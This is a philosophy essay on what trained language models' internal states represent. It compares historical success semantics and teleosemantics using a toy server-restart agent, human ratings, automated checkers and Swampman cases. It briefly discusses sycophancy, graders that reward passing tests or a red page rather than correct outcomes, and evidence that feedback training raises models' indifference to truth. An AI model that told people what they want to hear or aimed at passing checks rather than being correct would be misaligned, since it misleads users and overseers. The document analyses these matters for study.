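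It is harder to explain how a judgment about a whole response gives a function to a particular state. Many states contribute to a response, and some may affect only its style. To show that one of them has the function of tracking Australia's capital, we would need to show that tuning strengthened or preserved its influence because it carried information about the capital. The toy case makes this plausible, but the judges' preference alone doesn't establish it.

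The argument also implies that deploying a frozen model doesn't by itself give its states new functions. SayCan, for example, uses a language model to break instructions into simple steps for a robot, but its developers did not train the model further on the robot's successes and failures. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot adds nothing to the meaning of the model's states. The same would be true of a frozen language model connected to a server, even if it ended many outages.

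### Where the theories need history

Papineau observes that success semantics and teleosemantics both accept something like the belief rule. They disagree about whether desires, and the systems that serve them, must have biological functions. The historical reading makes the disagreement smaller by using past reward to fix what a desire is for. Combined with the belief rule, it gives a theory we can call historical success semantics. The remaining difference is this:

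- **Historical success semantics** needs history only for desires. Once past reward has fixed a desire's satisfaction condition, a belief's truth condition is the state of affairs in which the actions it *now* tends to cause would satisfy that desire. It doesn't matter how the belief state arose.
- **Teleosemantics** needs history for the belief state itself, or for the mechanism that makes or uses it. Past selection or learning must explain why the state or the mechanism exists.

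A duplicate of the model that arose by pure chance, like philosophers' imaginary human duplicate, Swampman, has no beliefs on either theory. But the theories can differ about a frozen model in a new job. If an operator connects a language model to a server, the model's states start to guide actions that they never guided in training. On historical success semantics, the states can gain new truth conditions immediately if the actions serve a desire that past reward fixed. On teleosemantics, they can do so only if their existing functions cover the new job.

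Papineau's theory is so close to historical success semantics that the two usually give the same result. One difference is that in Papineau's theory beliefs have purposes of their own, and a belief may have more than one. Suppose evolution has disposed people to believe, before an unavoidable fight, that they won't be injured, because this stops them from flinching. The belief then serves a biological purpose even when it is false. Papineau calls this a "special" purpose and says that only the "normal" purpose, satisfying desires, determines the truth condition. Someone who wants above all to avoid injury will get what they want only if the belief is true. Historical success semantics gives the same truth condition without distinguishing between the belief's purposes, because it depends only on whether the action would satisfy the desire.

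This advantage shrinks when beliefs lead to action through reasoning. An agent with true beliefs can still fail if it reasons badly and chooses the wrong action. The belief rule must therefore apply only to actions that follow validly from the belief. But valid reasoning is defined as never leading from truth to falsehood, so the rule relies on the notion of truth it was supposed to define.

Papineau avoids the circle by giving the reasoning mechanism a function too. Its function is to produce new beliefs whose conditions hold whenever the conditions of the old beliefs hold. This lets him define truth and validity together. If historical success semantics used this answer, it would need a history for the reasoning mechanism as well as for the desires. The alternative is to choose the interpretation on which the model's present reasoning is mostly valid, but several interpretations might do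 equally well. So the claim that only desires need a history is safer for simple states like S, which lead straight to action, than for a language model that reasons at length before it acts.

### Three states that test the difference

The two theories come apart more clearly in the following examples:

- **The Heron state.** A language model learned to predict text, and its developers then rewarded it for ending outages and froze it. A new prompt tells it that a server called Heron, which it never encountered in training, is down. The model enters an internal state it has never been in before and restarts Heron.
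- **The prediction state.** While learning to predict text, and before any reward, a language model develops a state that tracks whether the server in a passage is down.
- **The alarm state.** The restart agent has a spare input from an alarm that never sounded in training. By accident, someone wired the alarm so that it causes restarts through θ, the same weight that S uses. The alarm first sounds after freezing, and the agent restarts the server.

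| State | Historical success semantics | Teleosemantics |
|---|---|---|
| Heron state (new prompt) | True if Heron is down, provided that the model's desire covers new servers | Same truth condition, but only if the state derives a function from the mechanism that made it |
| Prediction state (before any reward) | No truth condition until reward supplies a desire | A truth condition if tracking the world improved prediction |
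| Alarm state (never guided a rewarded action) | True if the server is down | No truth condition, because neither the state nor its wiring has a function |

The Heron state seems difficult for teleosemantics because it has no past. The best reply is Millikan's idea of a derived function. A chameleon's colour-changing system has the function of matching its skin to whatever is behind it. If the chameleon sits on a branch of an unusual brown, its new colour has the function of matching that branch, even if no chameleon has ever been that colour. A honeybee's dance can likewise indicate nectar at a combination of distance and direction that no earlier dance has indicated. Papineau extends the idea to new thoughts built from familiar concepts, such as "old tables make good toothpicks", which he doubts anyone had thought before he wrote it.

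If training favoured a general mechanism that turns descriptions of servers into states that guide action, the Heron state can get its function from that mechanism. The reply works only if the states are systematically related to what they represent, as in the bees' dance, whose length varies with the distance to the nectar. A model that had only memorised what to do about particular servers would have no such mechanism.

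One small network, Othello-GPT, does seem to have a general mechanism of this kind. It learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without any description of the board or the rules. Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers trained a second program to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, and that this program was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The researchers also trained the network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and it did equally well on those games, which it could not have memorised. Language models learn from much messier material, so this result makes a general mechanism for servers plausible but doesn't show that there is one.

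Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest another way new states could get functions. When a prompt contains examples of a task, a model may in effect work out the task's goal and favour internal states that serve it, without changing its weights. This reply applies to fewer cases and does not cover the prompt about Heron, which contains no examples. It is also less clear that favouring a state while processing one prompt gives that state the kind of history that a selected-effects function requires.

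Historical success semantics also faces the problem of novelty. The developers never rewarded the model for reviving Heron, so we need a reason to think it wants outages in general to end, not just those on the servers used in training. Papineau's theory of desire faces a similar objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man who wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, a desire with no history of selection. Papineau could reply that we build such desires from concepts that already have content. So both theories must explain how a limited past can cover new cases. Historical success semantics has to explain this for desires, and teleosemantics has to explain it for the mechanisms behind beliefs as well.

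The prediction state gives teleosemantics its clearest advantage, because a model with no history of reward may already have states with functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. A model that tracks the situation can therefore predict text more economically than one that memorises descriptions. When researchers changed Othello-GPT's internal state for a square from representing the opponent's piece to representing the player's own, the predicted moves changed as if the board had changed. The network was using this state to predict moves, so training plausibly favoured the state because it tracked the board.

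However, Othello is an unusually easy case. The list of moves determines the position exactly, so tracking the board is equivalent to tracking a fact about the text. A server's real status, by contrast, can differ from what a text says about it. If a passage wrongly reports that a server is down, the next sentence will probably continue the false report, and a state that matches the report will predict it better than a state that matches the server. Tracking the server's real status may still help if the passage later corrects the mistake. But text prediction seems to favour states that track what a text describes, whether or not it is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that prediction may be enough in limited domains.

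Historical success semantics could also try to give the prediction state content before any reward, by treating accurate prediction as the model's goal. The state would then be true when it led to the right next word, so it would be about the text and wouldn't be a belief about a server. Once the developers reward the model for ending outages, the same state can help guide restarts and become a belief that the server is down, even if the reward hardly changes the state itself.

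The alarm state counts against historical success semantics, at least in its simplest form. Suppose the alarm is the building's fire alarm. A restart it causes satisfies the desire only if the server is down, so the theory implies that every fire drill gives the agent a false belief about the server. Under teleosemantics, the restart is an accident rather than a mistake about the server, which seems more natural.

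One way to repair historical success semantics is to require a belief state to carry some information about what it represents. The fire alarm would fail this requirement, because it sounds whether or not the server is down. The requirement, which resembles one of Shea's, concerns how things are now, so it doesn't depend on the state's history.

If the alarm is instead a reliable detector of outages, the repaired theory gives the more natural result. The first time the detector sounds, the agent restarts a dead server for what looks like the right reason, but teleosemantics still implies that the state is not a correct representation. Shea also allows functions that come from design, so the state could have a function if an engineer had connected the detector on purpose. But in the example the wiring was an accident, and a designed function would come from the engineer's intentions.

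A state that no longer causes any action is harder for both theories to explain. Papineau points out that beliefs about distant parts of the universe may never affect what anyone does, and replies that we can ask what would satisfy the agent's desires if the agent acted on such a belief. For some beliefs, such as the belief that there are no agents, this question makes no sense. Papineau then relies on the belief's component concepts, which get their content from other beliefs that do guide action. Either theory could use this answer for a language model, but only if the model's states have reusable parts. A single idle switch in the restart agent would have no content on either theory.

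### Whether adjusting weights by gradient is selection

Teleosemantics can apply to trained models only if training creates functions. Goldstein and Levinstein describe training as artificial selection because it tends to keep weights that reduce a model's error, much as evolution tends to keep traits that help animals reproduce. They point out that genetic mutations are random, an important difference from training, which changes each weight in the direction that should reduce the error. They don't think this difference matters for teleosemantics, because both processes give a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways to pursue it.

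A clear goal is not enough, though. An engineer who keeps improving a bridge has one too, but the bridge gets its function from the engineer's intentions. Teleosemantics can't explain all content this way, because intentions already have content. Papineau therefore says that the basic kind of representation needs selection to act as a "blind" designer. Gradient training isn't random, but it is blind in this sense, because the update rule uses the current weights and a measure of success and doesn't need to represent what any internal state will come to mean. So the theory doesn't become circular just because the changes are directed.

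Another reason to doubt that all gradient training is selection is that selection usually works on existing variants and keeps some of them because of what they did. In reward training, the actions the model tries are such variants. The restart agent's first success raised θ by 0.25, but θ would have stayed the same if the agent had done nothing. Reward shapes an animal's behaviour in much the same way, and teleosemantics already accepts this as a source of functions.

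Suppose the developers instead train the same agent by giving it the correct answer at each red page. The standard rule changes θ by α(c − p), where c is 1 if a restart was correct and 0 if it was not. With α and p both at 0.5, as they were for that first success, an outage raises θ by 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 *whether or not the agent restarted*. The step is the same size as before, but training now raises θ because a higher θ would have made the correct answer more likely, not because a restart had a good effect. Text prediction works this way, since training compares the model's probabilities with the actual next word. DPO is closer to reward training, because it favours one existing response over another.

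A defender could reply that training takes many steps. Once an early step has strengthened a connection, the connection affects later predictions, and if it makes them worse, later steps will tend to weaken it. What the connection did during training therefore helps explain why it is still there at the end. Justin Garson has argued that selection requires only that some things last longer than others because of their effects, not that they copy themselves. He wanted to include selection among structures in the brain, and a connection that survives training because it improves predictions seems similar.

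Whether text prediction counts as selection depends on how loosely we use the word. Reward training is more clearly a form of selection, because the model's own actions supply the variation and their results determine which tendencies grow. Historical success semantics doesn't depend on what counts as selection, since it requires only that past rewards explain why the model now pursues a certain outcome. For the same reason, it can't explain the content of a model that has learned only to predict text, unless that model gets its desires from somewhere else.

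## Which outcomes and internal states a training reward selects

Each reward in training coincided with a dead server, a red page and a particular result on the developers' test. So even if past rewards can fix what S is about, defenders of the historical reading need a reason to treat one of these as the truth condition of S rather than another. Choosing is harder when the system is a language model, because its rewards may depend on what people think is true.

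### The server, the page and the test

On the historical reading, S is true if a restart would produce the outcome that earned rewards in training. A proposed truth condition can therefore fail because restarts earn no reward when it holds, or because they earn one when it doesn't. The table counts both kinds of case among the 400 red pages, assuming for simplicity that the agent restarted the server at every one. It compares the original grader, which tests the server, with one that checks only the colour of the page.

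| Grader | Proposed truth condition for S | Restarts that earned +1 when the condition held | Restarts that earned +1 when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the server | The server is down | 392 of 392 | 0 of 8 |
| Tests the server | The page is red | 392 of 400 | No cases |
| Checks the page | The server is down | 392 of 392 | 8 of 8 |
| Checks the page | The page is red | 400 of 400 | No cases |

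When the grader tests the server, if S means "the server is down", S was true for every restart that succeeded and false for every restart that failed. If S means "the page is red", it was true in eight cases where acting on it failed. A red page isn't necessary for success either, since a restart would revive a dead server whatever the colour of the page.

When the grader checks only the page, the server's state doesn't affect the reward, so the eight unnecessary restarts get the same reward as the others. The outcome that training favours is then a restart at a red page, so S is true whenever the page is red. The two agents would behave almost identically, because their average rewards per red page differ only slightly (0.96 versus 1).

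The philosopher Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses an example of Shea's with the same structure. A frog snaps its tongue at little black flying things. The habit became established because those things were usually flies, or at least nutritious, not because they were little and black, so the frog fails if it catches a black speck that isn't food. The example leaves open whether the frog's target is flies or food, which suggests that a history of success can rule out some candidate targets without reducing them to one.

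If all 400 red pages in training had been correct, restarts would have earned +1 in all 400 cases on either proposal, and there would have been no restarts when either condition was false. We could not then use the record of rewards to decide between the server and the page.

The historical reading can also use facts about how the grader worked, because they concern the equipment that shaped θ, not what Ada or Bruno might do next. The original test took its input from the server, so the server's state caused each reward and the colour of the page did not. If a page had been wrong, the test would have produced a reward of −1.

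But S could instead be about the result of the test, which is also in the causal chain. Suppose the test missed four of the 392 outages. "The server is down" would then be true in 392 cases, but only 388 of them would have earned +1, whereas "the test will detect an outage" would fit every reward. If we always chose the condition that best fit the rewards, S would be about the test, whatever test the developers had used. By the same reasoning, a rat's state would be about signals from its own tongue, because those signals come between the food and the learning.

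A defender of the server therefore can't rely on fit alone, but could look for what stayed the same while other links in the chain varied. Servers go down because of power cuts, memory faults and bad updates, and the developers might have replaced one test with another halfway through training. If restarts earned rewards throughout, these episodes had the outage in common. This extends Dretske's point about a creature whose cues change while the condition they indicate stays the same. This approach helps only if the links varied. If the developers used a single test with a single fault throughout, it is much less clear that training favoured ending outages in general over ending the outages that this test could detect.

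### Human ratings

When developers train a language model on human ratings, a person's judgement replaces the server test. Raters tend to approve of claims they believe, whether or not the claims are true. If a rater believes all 400 of a model's answers but only 392 are true, all 400 still earn approval, just as all 400 restarts did when the grader only checked the page.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) argues that the internal states of a model trained only on text represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them toward the beliefs people express in text and ratings. It also argues that at least one ability relevant to the world, understanding, doesn't require states that are about the world, so it doesn't conclude that models understand nothing.

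Human approval is a fact that a model can track well or badly. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, points out that raters may approve of agreement, deference or a confident manner, and that training can make a model's behaviour depend closely on these preferences. His clearest case is sycophancy, in which a model accurately tracks the wrong target, telling people what they want to hear.

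*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) goes further, claiming that nothing guarantees any representational relation between a language model and the world, because people can freely alter both the training text and the ratings. This seems too strong, because what matters is what the ratings actually depended on. The developers could also have altered the server test, but that possibility doesn't change what the test responded to when they left it alone.

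An example from Iwan Williams helps separate the possible standards. Suppose Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard, and a model still answers "Warsaw". The answer fails if the model's task is to name the capital, but succeeds if the task is to predict the next word in human text, because most people would still write "Warsaw". We can add a third task, winning the approval of a rater who hasn't heard the news, and the answer succeeds at that too.

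In other cases, raters would approve a different answer from the one text statistics predict. Williams thinks it likely that text pairs Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. A model that followed those statistics might answer "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, and a rater who knew the capital would reject it. So training on ratings does add something to text prediction, but the Polish case shows that it doesn't quite select for truth.

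Williams nevertheless thinks that human feedback can give a model tasks that involve truth. Many language models are "text-bound", with only text as input and output, so it is hard to see how their success could depend on anything else. Williams answers that a model's tasks depend on what stabilised its dispositions in training. Text prediction favours probable continuations, but human feedback selects against false answers *because* they are false, so success can depend on a fact outside the text.

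*Are language models rational?* (2024) similarly concludes that rewarding truthfulness in fine-tuning can turn states that were only representations into beliefs, because truth can become part of the standard for those states.

Both arguments cover the rater's beliefs too briefly. A rater rejects a false answer because she *believes* it is false, so an answer's falsehood affects its rating only through her beliefs. The rater in the Polish example would reject the true answer, "Kraków". The view that fine-tuning directs states toward human beliefs is therefore compatible with most false answers getting low ratings, since most of the relevant beliefs are true.

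*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes the more sceptical view that feedback does not change what a model's beliefs are about. It argues that developers train language models to predict tokens (words or parts of words) throughout training, and that feedback only helps settle which completion counts as correct. Any beliefs a model has would therefore be about correlations between tokens. This account fits fine-tuning on example answers reasonably well, but it fits reward training less well, because the update depends on how a whole response scored and there may be no correct next token. For example, two responses that share hardly any words can earn the same reward because both name the right city.

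### Whether the link to the world is borrowed

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that a language model's connection to the world belongs to its raters. He grants that training is a kind of selection, but asks what it selects for. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so the animal whose states have content also benefits or suffers from its own contact with flies. A language model is selected by people who have dealt with the world in its place. They compare its text with their own beliefs, and the model receives only a number.

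Cojocariu accepts that text preserves much of the world's structure, and that a causal chain runs from real fires, through people who write about them, to a model's weights. He denies that this is enough. An AI-generated picture of a cat can look exactly like a photograph, even though no cat was in front of a camera. He also imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. They soon adapt their use of "outside" to a place where going out unprotected is fatal, but the model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air.

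The objection applies to the restart agent as much as to a language model. The agent gains nothing when a server revives, and its rewards were also numbers from equipment outside it. If a borrowed link to the world were never enough, S would not be about the server even if the test had been perfect. Cojocariu could accept this, because he thinks an organism's own encounters with the world come before any content. But his objection would then be to the historical reading as a whole, and it would not show that ratings make a model's states about *raters' beliefs*.

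The Mars example is also less damaging than it looks. Going outside for air would be terrible advice on Mars, and the natural explanation is that the model is wrong about what is outside. Cojocariu can reply that only the settlers give the advice this meaning, which may be right, but the example alone doesn't show it.

Someone who thinks a language model's internal states are about the world can return to Coelho Mollo and Millière's point that people's links to the world are often indirect too, though they concede that a language model's *complete* dependence on such links is a substantial difference from the biological case. But if training favours accurate answers, the raters link the model to the facts, as the test linked the restart agent to the server.

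This reply is more convincing when there are many raters, because we can then ask what their judgements have in common. Suppose three people judge whether each answer is true, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the reward follows the majority, it agrees with the truth about 97% of the time but with any one rater only 91%. The truth explains the rewards better than any one rater's beliefs do, and also explains why the raters usually agree.

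But if all three raters have learned the same falsehood, their shared belief explains the rewards better than the truth does. The truth condition of a model's states might then vary by subject. A state that tracks capital cities could be about the cities, while a state that tracks a popular medical myth could be about what people believe. This is untidy, but it seems better than giving the same answer for every kind of rating. It also gives developers some control over what the states are about, since raters who look up answers in different sources are less likely to share mistakes than raters who rely on memory.

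Perhaps neither description is right. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents might be partly "alien", because its training selects for features that don't match human concepts. For example, a reward might favour claims that would survive two minutes' checking by a moderately careful person. This category is not the same as true claims or popular claims, and we have no word for it.

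*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) derives functions from what people design, deploy or use a system to do, which would avoid the dispute about raters. On this view, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if its training favoured something else. An internal state's function is whatever it contributes to that job, even if nobody knows how the state works. For example, the Romans wanted concrete that would last in seawater, and the mineral structures that made it last had the function of resisting fractures, even though the Romans could not have conceived of those structures.

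On this account, S could be about the server even if the grader had only checked the page, as long as the operators use the agent to end outages. The paper argues that this suits researchers who study a model's internal states, because they usually want to explain how well it does its present job. That is a good reason to describe the states this way, but the account answers a different question from the historical reading, because it replaces the goal that past reward gave the model with the goals of the people who use it.

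### Automatically checked answers

Developers can have a program check each answer instead of relying on raters' opinions. The program might run a model's code, verify a proof or compare an arithmetic answer with the correct result. Reynolds thinks rewards based on these checks can tie a model's later output more firmly to the facts than raters' approval can, because the corrections in training depended on a standard independent of approval.

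How far this determines what an internal state means depends on the checker. Suppose a model writes a program to sort lists, and the developers test it on ten lists, none of them empty. A program that crashes on an empty list passes every test and gets the full reward. An internal state that led the model to submit the program might mean that the program is correct, or only that it will pass the tests. This is the same choice as the one between the server and the page. If the tests never include an empty list, the record of rewards can't determine which meaning the state has.

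For mathematical problems, the checker may compare the model's answer with a stored list of answers. If eight of 400 stored answers are wrong, the model loses reward for solving those eight problems correctly. A state that tracked the list would then lead to more reward than a state that tracked the mathematics. But training may use thousands of lists from different authors, with different mistakes, and the model usually can't see them. Its best way to match them is then to work out the right answer, so the rewards again have mathematical truth in common. A formal proof checker makes even fewer errors. It accepts almost all valid proofs and rejects almost all invalid ones, although a valid proof may still prove a different statement from the one intended.

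Reynolds distinguishes a belief's content from the model's ability to correct mistakes. Errors of the kinds the checker covers can lead to improvements only while the checker runs, and it stops when training ends. A model that learned arithmetic from a checker, he writes, "still can't tell you whether today's figure is right". This is compatible with the historical reading, which requires only that past corrections set a standard.

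### What post-training changes inside a model

Besides selecting an outcome, a reward might create or reshape belief-like states, or it might mostly change what existing states do. In the restart agent it did only the latter, since it changed only θ and left S as it was. Historical success semantics is compatible with this, but the argument from preference tuning works only if training favoured particular states because they track facts.

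Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that, across ten language models and seven training algorithms, reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of the weights and left the rest effectively unchanged. Training only the weights in such a subset recovered the performance of full training and produced nearly the same model.

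This makes it less likely that reward rebuilds everything a model learned from text. But we can't tell from the number of changed weights which internal states changed. The restart agent has one weight, and changing it altered everything the agent did. Almost all the weight matrices received some changes, so the changes weren't confined to one part of the network that we could identify with desire. An unchanged weight may also have helped to earn rewards throughout training, which would explain why it didn't change.

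In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of models that had only learned from text with that of post-trained versions of the same models. Post-training didn't change where the models stored factual knowledge, but it adapted some representations of that knowledge and added others. A direction in the network's activity that separates true statements from false ones was very similar before and after, and the researchers could use the original model's direction to influence the post-trained model. The direction associated with refusing a request differed more and transferred less well.

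These results suggest that post-trained models inherit a direction that tracks truth, and that post-training changes this direction less than it changes what governs the model's conduct. They don't establish that the direction is *about* truth. Most true statements in a test set are also ones that people believe and write down, so the direction might separate popular claims from unpopular ones. To tell these apart, researchers would need many false statements that most people accept. The post-trained models had also gone through more than reward training, so researchers can't attribute every difference to reward.

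*Machine Bullshit* (Liang et al., 2025) measures a model's indifference to truth by comparing what it asserts with what it seems to believe. The index is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between the model's own probability for a claim and whether it asserts the claim to a user. It is 0 if the assertions follow the probabilities perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. In tests on several sets of scenarios, including a new set of 2,400 for 100 kinds of AI assistant, training on human feedback raised this index.

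That finding fits the idea that reward changes how existing states are used. If approval had replaced truth as the standard for the model's estimates, we might expect both its estimates and its assertions to shift toward what users like. A growing gap between them suggests that the estimates still depend on something else, which could be the facts or just what the training text made probable. The researchers also had to get the estimates by questioning the model in another format, so they compared two kinds of output, not an output with a directly observed belief.

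In *The Value Axis* (June 2026), Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey looked for a state in the language model Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and learns only whether each attempt earned +1 or −1. In the paragraph where the player first applied a criterion it had already discovered, they took the model's average internal activity after the word or mark that met the criterion and subtracted its average activity before it. They call the resulting direction in the network's activity the value axis.

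The axis generalised well beyond the game. On 25 new criteria, it distinguished text before the success from text after it with a score above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On problems from a mathematics competition, activity along the axis was higher when the model expected its answer to be correct, and it dropped just before the model changed its approach. Artificially raising the activity made the model more likely to persist with its approach, and lowering it made the model reconsider more often.

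They then used direct preference optimization to produce 50 versions of the model that each learned to choose one particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. The share of trials in which the target word had the highest activity along the axis rose from 21%, which is close to chance, to 36.2% after training. In ten versions that learned to avoid a word, the share of trials in which that word had the lowest activity rose from 21.9% to 27.3%, although neither kind of training included any reference to confidence or success.

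The effect spread to unrelated work. The researchers asked 20 of the versions to solve 225 programming problems and to use their preferred word when naming things in the code. These versions wrote fewer comments and shorter programs, as they did when the researchers raised the activity directly. Other words had no such effect.

Here the training changed what *triggers* an existing state, which the restart agent's training never did. This case also raises the problem of the page and the server in a real network. High activity could mean that the current approach will succeed, in which case it is mistaken in the programming problems, because a variable called "grapefruit" doesn't make code more reliable. It could also mean that the output resembles what training favoured, in which case there is no mistake. The state's effects support the first reading, since it makes the model explain less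 and persist with its approach, which is useful only if the approach is working. The preference training supports the second. Applying the historical reading would require finding out which of these explains why the axis has its effects, and Jiang and colleagues didn't investigate whether the axis came from learning to predict text or from later training.

The researchers interpret the axis as the model's confidence in what it is doing, rather than a desire for the preferred word, because raising the activity on one of the options in the user's list didn't make the model choose it more often. The effect doesn't depend on reward. After fine-tuning on worked answers to school mathematics and science questions, activity along the axis also rose for new questions from the same sets, but not for a different set of mathematics problems. Jiang and colleagues mention a similar finding by Han, Chalmers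 and Izmailov, also from 2026, that reinforcement learning recruits a "functional welfare axis" whose effects carry over between tasks. Both studies examine general signals of how things are going, so they provide less evidence about states with specific contents, such as one that tracks whether a server is down.

Iwan Williams proposes a more direct experiment for identifying specific contents. Researchers would adjust a model's internal states so that the relations among them more closely matched the real relations between countries and capitals. Separately, they would adjust the states to match the statistics of how the words occur together. The change that improved performance more would show which structure the model was using.

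Williams describes work by Chen and colleagues (2023), who found internal states in two language models that varied with the latitude and longitude of cities. Pushing these states away from the correct values made the models much worse at naming the country a city is in, while pushing them toward the correct values helped only a little. Williams objects that the researchers counted correct answers as success, although neither model had received human feedback and so, by his account, success should have meant producing probable text. The researchers also didn't test whether changing how well the states matched word statistics would have had a larger effect.

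The experiment could include raters' beliefs as a third structure. Researchers could train a model on ratings from people who share known mistakes about geography, then adjust its states to match either the real map or the mistaken one. Matching the mistaken map would probably earn more approval, while matching the real map would produce more true answers. The researchers would have to decide whether the model's goal is approval or truth before they could say which change improved its performance. The experiment can show which structure the model relies on to reach a given goal, but the choice of goal depends on what we take the past rewards to have selected.

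## Models with the same weights and different histories

Suppose developers train two restart agents, one with a grader that tests the server and one with a grader that checks only the colour of the page. They stop training each agent when its weight θ reaches 3.9, at which point it restarts the server in response to 98% of red pages. On the historical reading, S in the first agent means that the server is down, while S in the second means that the page is red. Yet no test of the agents' behaviour could show which grader each was trained with, so it seems strange that their states should differ in meaning.

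### Whether the weights make history irrelevant

In statistical terms, the weights "screen off" the history. Once we know the weights and the input, learning about the past rewards doesn't change the probability of any output:

P(output | weights, input, past rewards) = P(output | weights, input)

The restart agent's probability of a restart is σ(3.9) = 0.98 however θ came to be 3.9. The same holds for a frozen language model, provided that the input includes everything in its context window. This suggests an argument against the historical reading:

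1. Two frozen models with the same weights would respond to the same inputs in the same way, whatever rewards shaped them.
2. If two models in the same surroundings have the same internal states and would respond to all inputs in the same way, those states have the same meanings.
3. Therefore, the states of two frozen models with the same weights and surroundings have the same meanings, whatever rewards shaped them.

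Historical theorists accept premise 1 and reject premise 2. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, sets out the case for something like premise 2 before arguing against it. The case is that truth conditions are useful because they let us predict success as well as movement. If we know that a signal in a frog's brain means there is an insect in a certain place, we can predict when the frog's tongue will catch something, not just when it will shoot out. But that pattern exists in the present, and we can find it without knowing about the frog's ancestors. Someone who accepts premise 2 can still say that history *caused* the frog to have meaningful states, while denying that history is part of what their meaning consists in.

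However, many properties depend on where a thing came from rather than how it behaves. A forged banknote is still a forgery even if every machine accepts it. So premise 2 isn't true of properties in general, and it needs an argument specific to meaning.

History also seems to affect what counts as a failure. Suppose a memory error flips the sign of the trained agent's weight, so that θ becomes −3.9 and the agent restarts at only 2% of red pages. We would naturally say that the agent now fails at what it learned to do. But an untrained agent that got the same weight from a random process would have nothing to fail at. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* makes a similar comparison with people. If something scrambled the philosopher Ruth Millikan's brain, we might say that she now had many false beliefs about her family and her cats. We would be much less inclined to say this of a creature that came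 into existence by chance with the same scrambled brain. These judgements count against premise 2, though not decisively, since we may only be comparing the damaged agent with its earlier self.

Four cases help show how much history a theory of content requires and whether one model can inherit another's history. The table gives the truth condition that each of the two historical theories seems to imply for S. "The original" is the agent that developers trained with the server test.

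| Model | Historical success semantics | Teleosemantics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance duplicate of the original | None | None |
| Copy of the original's weights | The server is down | The server is down |
| Model trained to imitate the original | Depends on whether the original's goal passes to it | Perhaps that the page is red |
| Student trained on the original's successes | Plausibly that the server is down | Plausibly that the server is down |

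A theory based only on what a model tends to do now must treat the chance duplicate and the copy exactly like the original.

### A chance duplicate

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. This Swampman would walk and talk like Davidson but would have no past. Theories on which thought requires a history imply that he could not have thoughts, for example about the wetness of the water he is standing in, and this seems odd.

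A chance duplicate of a model would be a file whose random bits happened to match the model's weights. If someone reused the restart agent's program and filled its one weight with 16 random bits, the result would match the original about once in 65,536 attempts. For a language model with eight billion 16-bit weights, the expected number of attempts has more than 38 billion digits.

This difference matters for a well-known defence of teleosemantics. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), Papineau argued that the theory is a scientific discovery about what fills the role of belief in the actual world, much as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. An imaginary Swampman doesn't refute teleosemantics, just as an imaginary liquid that resembles water but has a different composition doesn't refute the chemists. Papineau admits that *actual* Swamppeople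 could count against the theory. It could set aside a few of them for simplicity, but if they were common, states with a history of selection would not be what fills the role of belief.

The defence works for large language models because chance duplicates of them will never be common. But it can't rely on chance duplicates of the restart agent being imaginary, since anyone with a computer could make thousands of them. This probably does little damage to teleosemantics, because few people feel strongly that an agent with one randomly set weight has beliefs.

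Papineau also answers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson's objection that we don't care about a state's history. Suppose a surgeon replaces a damaged part of a patient's brain with an implant that, unknown to anyone, formed by chance but is identical to one an engineer designed. If the implant restored all the patient's lost abilities, it would be absurd for the patient to complain about its history. Likewise, operators wouldn't mind if random errors had overwritten their trained agent with identical bits. Papineau replies that we care about the role a state plays, not what fills that role. A thirsty traveller would happily drink the imaginary liquid, even though it isn't water. This reply seems fair, but in making it Papineau concedes that the history makes no practical difference to the patient or the operators.

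Millikan replies to the Swampman case that members of a scientific category must resemble one another for a reason, whereas Swampman resembles people only by accident. Peter Schulte doubts that the comparison with water supports this kind of reply. Water's composition explains how it behaves, but a mental state's history doesn't explain how the state works now, since Swampman's states work the same way without that history.

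Papineau answers in the 2022 paper that history does explain why certain features keep occurring together. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses and can swoop because natural selection shaped each of them to catch insects in flight. Animals' systems of representation also share many features, such as recognising one thing from many different stimuli, although they evolved separately many times. Papineau concludes that the shared pressure to fit behaviour to circumstances is what makes these systems representational, and that Swampman would not represent anything. In 2001 he had left open whether Swampman would, treating it as a question about how we use words like "belief".

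This is a good reason to think that representing systems, as a group, have a history of selection. It gives less support to the claim that two agents with the same weights can represent different things, because the features that occur together would be the same in both.

Shea is more lenient towards Swampman. A robot assembled by chance in an earthquake might happen to roll to one spot on a workbench. Reaching that spot is at first neither a success nor a failure, but it becomes the robot's function if there is a power point there and the robot keeps running because it recharges. Swampman would similarly acquire functions, and with them content, once he began to learn from feedback or his actions helped keep him alive. Millikan is stricter. According to *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor, 1998), she holds that without an evolutionary history Swampman could acquire only a replica of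 learning.

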